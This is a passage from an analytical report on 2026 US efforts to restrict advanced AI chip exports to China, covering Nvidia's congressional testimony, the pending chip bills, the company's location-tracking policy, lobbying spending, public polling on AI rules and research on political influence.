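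The rule was also more than a response to the scandal. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business". Eastland reported that Commerce acted at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### Huang before Congress

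On 1 December, Huang privately answered questions from leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China. He said he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and had been unaware of concerns that her company might be evading export controls. Members complained afterward that he had repeatedly said he did not know or did not recall. Mast accused him of "willful blindness".

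Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, appeared before the same committees the next day, and lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang. As an example, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Teter had testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang, during his trip to China with Trump, for a job handling Nvidia's government relations there. Meeks said Jensen Huang had not mentioned this, which would be an omission and less serious than a contradiction. Nvidia declined to comment. Both sessions were closed, so the public has only the lawmakers' accounts.

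The Senate Banking Committee held the public hearing on 3 December. Huang was the only witness at the televised session, according to the committee's official notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. A year earlier he had met only the committee's Republicans, in private. Several senators at the hearing had worked on the bills, including Banks, Warren, Pete Ricketts (who introduced the Match Act) and Dave McCormick (who backed limits on remote access).

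Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's chair, opened by warning that the inquiry was not something Huang could "endure and then hope it fades from public consciousness", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all documents and correspondence on the subject. Some correspondence may be lost, because Huang had told House members about disappearing messages with Trump. Scott also objected to smuggling, sales through third countries and remote access, and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

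In his opening statement, Huang accepted that smuggling was a real problem. He said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. That denial depends on what Nvidia believed, but American export rules treat deliberately avoiding facts as knowledge, so a company can break them even if no one there has seen proof. Mast's phrase about blindness was therefore close to a legal accusation, although no court has considered it.

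Warren went further and accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and perhaps to regulators, to justify sales to China. Her accusation partly concerned what he had known about diversion. Nvidia's decision to cut off Megaspeed in June 2025 lends some support to this, because a chief executive would normally hear about the loss of a major customer and the reason for it, but it does not show what Huang himself was told. To establish that he lied, the committee would need internal messages or testimony from colleagues, which may be why Scott wanted the documents kept.

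At the hearing, Warren also separated chip exports from the wider argument about AI, telling opponents of strict AI rules that they could still support the chip bills. She said she wanted to rein in AI development, but that whatever people thought about regulation, she had never met an American who believed the Chinese military should use American AI against the United States. Nvidia had linked the two subjects in 2025, when it described the Biden administration's chip limits as "doomer science fiction" and the GAIN AI Act as more of the same.

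The exchange with Banks was about that same act, which would have let American buyers claim chips before they could go to China. After Huang said the best chips should go to American companies, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had used $5 million and dozens of lobbyists against the bill. "And now you're saying you're for it?" he asked. Huang replied that he did not recall calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details.

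Huang had told reporters much the same in December 2025, when he was opposing the bill: Americans should come first. Wanting American customers to come first is consistent with thinking a law on the subject too burdensome. But Huang had publicly said the bill was worse than Biden's Diffusion Rule, and it is hard to see how he could have made that comparison without knowing what was in the bill.

### Nvidia accepts tracking

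Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report where processors are, so that the American government can audit them. Nvidia also signalled that it was open to supporting government limits on exports of advanced chips to US adversaries. Reuters called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

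In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had doubted that tracking was feasible. After the hearing, Nvidia called Fleet Intelligence a "new piece of technology", which would explain how tracking became possible by November. But Representative Bill Foster had said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do it, and the announcement makes his account more believable.

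The new policy is narrower than a law would be. It covers only Nvidia's chips, and only certain cloud companies rather than every foreign buyer. Nvidia could also drop it once attention fades. Smugglers who divert whole servers to a hidden site might disconnect them or tamper with the software, although a server that stops reporting would at least give investigators a lead.

Nvidia has been less willing to drop its argument that American limits help Huawei. In November trade groups similarly claimed that the three bills would give Chinese competitors more of the global market. Industry executives were most worried about mandatory tracking, which they expected to discourage export deals of every kind.

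This version of the argument is about customers outside China. Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from China, and it has never had permission to sell Blackwell chips there, so a ban on Blackwell would take away future business but would not give Huawei any of Nvidia's current sales. With tracking, Nvidia could lose a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf who does not want to report to Washington. Whether that buyer could get a Huawei chip instead depends on Huawei's limited output. Nvidia's own requirement will also test the argument, because foreign customers will now have to choose between accepting its software and finding another supplier.

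### What changed in Congress

In November the three bills gained the House support they had lacked. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both said they favoured including chip restrictions in the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders then approved all three bills. Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. The people who described these talks to Eastland said the bills had changed very little.

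The first report about Alice Huang appeared on 29 October, and on 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress after a campaign in which many candidates attacked the AI industry. Lawmakers and analysts who spoke to The Wall Street Journal credited both events. The new members do not take their seats until January, so much the same Congress that dropped the GAIN AI Act is still handling the defence bill. The election could change the outcome only by making sitting Republicans more nervous about looking friendly to the industry.

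Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that "vibes have definitely shifted". In November, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and 14 other security and AI specialists wrote to the Justice Department, urging it to investigate what Nvidia knew about smuggling. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who lost his primary in June, hoped the scandal would be "the final nail in the coffin" for the policy of selling chips to China.

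The content of the Overwatch Act may have made it easier for Republican leaders to agree. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips or the newer Vera Rubin chips, and a ban on selling them mostly writes his stated position into law. The ban doesn't affect the administration's H200 policy, which he would have been more likely to defend. In 2025, by contrast, the White House openly lobbied Congress against the GAIN AI Act, which would have interfered with sales Trump had approved.

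### The revised terms

Published accounts differ on how long the Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, described a permanent ban on sales to China and on remote access. Eastland, writing after Scott's approval, reported a ban of at least 18 months. Lawmakers circulated several versions in November, which may explain the difference. Eastland's account is more recent but relies on unnamed people, not published text.

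The 18-month ban would be shorter than the two-year ban that Mast's committee approved in January. If Trump signed the bill in December, the minimum period would end in mid-2028, while he was still in office. Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin chips, so Blackwell will be an older product by then. The administration could defend selling it to China with the argument it used for the H200, that Americans had something better. A permanent ban would prevent such sales unless Congress changed the law.

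The revised act also limits Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, a measure McCormick supported. These limits overlap with the November rule, which Commerce can withdraw by itself. Reuters reported that the act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, making it harder for a future administration to loosen them. This differs from the power to block individual sales in Mast's original bill. Neither Reuters nor Eastland mentions the 30-day wait for each licence that Mast first proposed.

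The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a location tracker or a way of monitoring inventory for advanced chips sent abroad. A tracker can show that a chip has been moved, but an inventory check may depend on the honesty of the company holding it. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Supermicro case fooled auditors with dummy servers, and a rule that relied on counting machines would have the same weakness. Commerce would decide many of these details after the bill passed.

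The Match Act still begins with a period of negotiation with allies, after which the administration would have to apply American controls to foreign companies. The one reported change helps the chipmaking toolmakers ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. An earlier draft would have stopped such companies from maintaining restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but they could now do so with American permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so refusing it would reduce what China can produce today as well as what it can build later. Officials would decide, and they could be as generous with maintenance as they were with H200 licences.

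### Waiting for a vote

On 6 December lawmakers were still negotiating, and neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill. On 3 December John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, had taken the first step towards a vote by filing a motion on a shell bill, a placeholder whose text senators replace later. He planned to use it to combine the defence bill with temporary government funding and a farm bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Thune said the defence bill had "come together" well enough to pass if there was a bill to carry it.

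The chip measures are no longer the main obstacle to a deal. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and Republicans need some Democratic votes in the Senate to renew it. Democrats want the package to cut off money for offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorises them, according to WSOC-TV's *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran*, an Associated Press story. Some Republicans are open to this, but Trump would have to agree. *US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026), a Reuters story, reported optimism in both parties about a deal. Even so, the chip measures could fail if the dispute over Iran leads most of their Democratic supporters to vote against the package.

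Trump could also refuse to sign. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of Brookings thought this unlikely because Trump wants the bill's military spending. Steinhauser estimated up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. He expected Trump to keep Huang at Nvidia in exchange for Congress getting more control over chips, though neither side has acknowledged such a bargain. Steinhauser's group campaigns for AI safety, but his estimate was modest, and he gave it before Scott's approval became public.

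If the package fails, supporters will have to start again in January with a Democratic majority that has promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration. Mast and Moolenaar will also lose their chairmanships in January. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick is to testify to the Senate Banking Committee under oath, in private, on 17 December. Lutnick's testimony is six days after the funding deadline, so senators may have to vote on the bills before they can ask him how he would enforce them.

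## Polling, lobbying records and research on influence

At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had used $5 million and dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by a group that wants less money in politics, put Nvidia's federal lobbying in 2025 at $4.95 million, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024. Banks's figure was about right, but that total covers the whole year and all of Nvidia's lobbying. Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the bill in September. Nvidia spent $1.9 million in the third quarter and about $1.5 million in the fourth, according to Legis1, a lobbying news service. At most $3.4 million could have gone to fighting the bill, and some of that probably paid for other work.

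The claim about dozens of lobbyists is better supported. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 28 people who reported lobbying on AI for Nvidia in 2025.

### Lobbying totals, 2022–2026

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash marks a year without a comparable total. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are not due until January 2027.

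| Organisation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19 | 19 | 24 | 26.3 | 13.1 (to June) |
| Nvidia | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 4.7 (to September) |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 | between 2.4 and 3.5 | 5.6 (to September) |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 3.75 (to September) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.5 (to August) | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 0 | 0 | 2.8 from April 2024 to early 2026 | in the 2024 figure | – |

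Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 figures come from the website PowerMap (2026), which mistakenly listed Meta's 2025 total as its 2024 total, though its OpenAI figures match Issue One's. Anthropic's 2025 total is a range based on three quarterly figures and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which reported that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz registered its first lobbying in the third quarter of 2023 and reported $120,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The American Bazaar reports $950,000 for all of 2023, which may include outside firms that the investor had already hired.

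Meta spends far more than the others, but it also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and content moderation. Andreessen Horowitz's reports include cryptocurrency proposals (Axios, 2025). Nvidia's and Anthropic's totals are more informative because export controls have been a main subject for both. According to their filings, Anthropic, the best-known corporate supporter of chip limits, has spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in 2026.

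Some published lobbying totals are higher than the companies' own reports. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' reports add up to $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which attributed the gap to the different accounting rules the companies use. Those rules make the companies hard to compare, but they can't explain why the same reports would produce two sums. POGO probably added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies. Companies that file their own reports must already include those fees, so adding them counts the money twice. The same practice would explain why Infobae gives Nvidia $6 million for 2025.

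Issue One concluded that the industry's lobbying "paid off". Nvidia won in 2025, when Trump reversed the H20 ban and negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act. But Nvidia spent a record $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026, and within weeks House leaders of both parties backed the chip restrictions it had fought. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that Anthropic's spending also rose while its relations with the administration worsened. Companies tend to spend most when they are most threatened, so the totals alone can't show whether the money helped.

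### What the filings omit

Lobbying reports contain little information about any particular bill. For the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported a single total of $1.29 million across five subject areas. One entry on trade covered the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the defence bill and export rules in general. The company reported contacts with both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the National Security Council.

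Safety groups' lobbying reports can be even vaguer. In the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying and described most of its work as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence". The only bills it named were that year's spending bills. It had also paid outside firms nearly $1 million by early 2026, according to Legis1.

The totals also follow different definitions of lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation use the one in the lobbying law. Nvidia uses the tax code's, which counts lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public but covers fewer executive-branch officials. Nvidia's total may therefore include some state lobbying and leave out talks with the officials who review chip licences. According to a shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, getting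 the full picture of a company's lobbying also requires searching 50 state databases. For one company, 25 of the 48 states examined did not disclose the amounts.

Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82 per cent of lobbyist-client pairings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91, and ITI, the association that asked Congress to remove the chip bills, had 45. The count covers anyone whose report mentions AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles, so it includes people who worked mostly on other subjects and misses those whose reports used vaguer words.

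The study concluded that this surge had "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists cannot show that. Corporate clients also do not all want the same thing. Microsoft, which had 63 of the lobbyists, supported the GAIN AI Act.

Election money and lobbying appear in separate records. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms, many times what the same companies spent on lobbying. It described the spending as one industry's effort to buy influence, although the donors paid for opposing sides of the fight over state laws. It also listed OpenAI as a donor, but OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC.

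Lobbying filings don't show what a chief executive gains from regular access to the president. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, pointed out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can lobby Trump in person as a member of the president's council of science advisers. Huang's conversations with Trump about the H20 chip probably mattered more to Nvidia than anything in its quarterly lobbying reports, even though they cost almost nothing.

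### What polls show about AI rules

Large majorities of Americans favour rules for AI, even if those rules slow its development. In April and May 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China and was founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose rules and 9 per cent chose speed. This appears to be the source of Issue One's statement that roughly 80 per cent of Americans support such rules.

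This result is more convincing because its sponsor, a group concerned with the race against China, had little reason to want it. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, asked 2,000 adults a more dramatic question. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Most people have no settled view on superhuman AI, and few would reject a demand for proof of safety, so this is weaker evidence of support for any actual bill.

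The Pew Research Center, which does not take a side on AI policy, surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty-two per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively, a figure that opponents of regulation can cite. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

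By 2026 the public felt most strongly about data centres. Campaign Legal Center cited a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. Opposition to a local data centre is weak evidence of support for safety testing or export controls, for the same reason that the November exit poll was hard to interpret.

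Pollsters have asked about chip sales to China much less often, and the answers would depend heavily on the wording because few voters know how an H200 differs from a Blackwell chip. A poll that asked whether the Chinese military should use American AI, as Warren framed the matter at the Senate hearing, would find that almost everyone agreed with her. A poll that asked whether China should depend on American technology or build its own might find support for Nvidia.

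No published poll or experiment appears to have tested the word "doomer" on voters or lawmakers. Researchers could easily do so by showing half of a sample an argument against a bill and the other half the same argument with the label added. The best available evidence is the campaigners' own choices. Think Big used the label against Alex Bores only in statements to the press, and its consultants evidently expected immigration enforcement to matter more to voters.

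### Can advertising change votes?

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) is the best-known reason to doubt that the super PACs got much for their money. The two political scientists combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign chose at random which voters to contact, then researchers compared how those voters and the others intended to vote. Their best estimate of the average effect on choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes had an effect, but it usually faded by election day.

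Most of these experiments tested visits, phone calls and letters, so they provide less evidence about television and almost none about influencers. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, studied elections from 2000 to 2018. It found that television advertising moved votes, and had more effect in races for lower offices than for president, presumably because voters know less about candidates for those offices. Its estimates rely on differences in how much advertising each area saw, so they are less reliable than those from a randomised experiment, but they cover a medium on which super PACs spend heavily.

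The finding of no effect applies fairly well to the general elections of November 2026, in which most voters chose by party, but poorly to the Democratic primary that Bores lost. Kalla and Broockman expected persuasion to be easier in primaries, where party labels can't guide voters. That makes it more plausible that Think Big's attacks took votes from Bores, and equally plausible that the larger sums spent on his side won him some.

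Neither study tests deterrence, which was probably Leading the Future's main purpose.

### Does the side with more money win in Congress?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, covers 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. The researchers found the issues by sampling lobbyists from federal disclosure reports and asking what they had been working on. They interviewed more than 300 people on the various sides, added up each side's resources, and followed what the government did. On about six in ten of the issues, nothing had changed after four years. A side's resources, including its lobbying budget and its members' campaign contributions, were only weakly related to whether it won.

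One reason was that each side usually included both rich and poor organisations. Another was that existing policy already reflected past contests, so wealthy interests often only had to prevent change. The study did not conclude that money was harmless. Its sample included only issues on which someone had hired a lobbyist, so it missed the problems of people who could not afford one.

This study is probably the most useful for understanding the chip bills, since many of its issues were technical and got little press coverage. The GAIN AI Act fits the pattern. In the quarter when Banks and Warren proposed it, Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), together more than three times Nvidia's $1.9 million. Most of their money went on other subjects, and Microsoft's support came late, but the richer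 companies' support did not save the bill. Nvidia was defending existing law and only needed the change to fail once.

The study is less helpful on the H200. Trump changed the policy on that chip without a vote, and Congress would need to pass a law to reverse him, so Nvidia already had the advantage of defending the existing policy before the Overwatch Act reached a committee.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. It argues that managers usually got their way as long as voters paid no attention, because politicians deferred to their expertise, and that managers lost much of that advantage once the subject became a public controversy. A few case studies can't prove a general rule, and Nvidia always faced opponents who had technical experts of their own. Still, the theory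 fits the timing of the three chip bills, which House leaders backed only after the headlines about a suspected spy.

### What access is worth

Lobbying firms sell connections as well as knowledge. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that former congressional aides who had become lobbyists brought in an average of 24 per cent less revenue after a senator they had worked for left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of the law had not changed, so clients must have been paying for their relationship with the senator.

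Lobbying reports list former congressional staff on both sides. One of Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican, and another had been chief counsel to Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat who opposed SB 1047. One of the two lobbyists on the 2024 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. These connections may get a lobbyist a meeting, but McCaul still publicly objected to selling military-grade AI technology to China.

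*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had given money to campaigns. In about a third of the requests, chosen at random, it mentioned that they were donors. Groups identified as donors were three to four times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a senior aide. The experiment shows that donations can increase access, but it did not measure whether the meetings changed a vote. It also involved ordinary donors in congressional districts, so its results may not apply to a chief executive whose company gave $25 million towards the White House ballroom. If anything, the president has more freedom than a member of Congress to act on such a meeting, since he can change an export rule without persuading a majority.

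### Research on AI companies' influence

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which asked how the industry might capture American regulation. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems officials considered. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned the companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking capture through strict rules.

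The interviews with 17 experts are a good guide to what to look for, but they record what the experts believe companies do and can't show how often it works. The group is also too small for the counts to rank the methods. The study predates Leading the Future and concerns the regulation of AI models, so it offers little evidence about chip exports. Agenda-setting does seem relevant to chip exports, and Nvidia's "doomer" remarks are an example.

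Later work on AI policy mostly expands on single items in this list. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that technology companies pay for so much AI research that they influence the evidence regulators rely on, and that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay rules. Its comparison of these companies with tobacco companies is an argument from history and does not measure how much research funding has changed any AI law. The comparison is awkward for both sides of the chip debate, because Anthropic and Nvidia each circulate the estimates of Huawei's strength that suit them.

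Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes the related argument that a company can use its own published safety evaluations and safeguards to persuade officials to let it oversee itself. The paper is a legal analysis of how this could work and does not count actual cases.

Older research on public comments, which agencies invite before they finish a rule, comes closest to measuring influence over agencies. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies changed their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no such effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how comments bring evidence to regulators, cites the paper. Commenters have less opportunity to influence export rules because the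 Commerce Department can put a rule into force before taking comments, as it did in November with the rule on overseas data centres. Researchers can compare comments with final rules because both are public, but they have no such record of Huang's conversations with Trump, some of which took place in disappearing messages.
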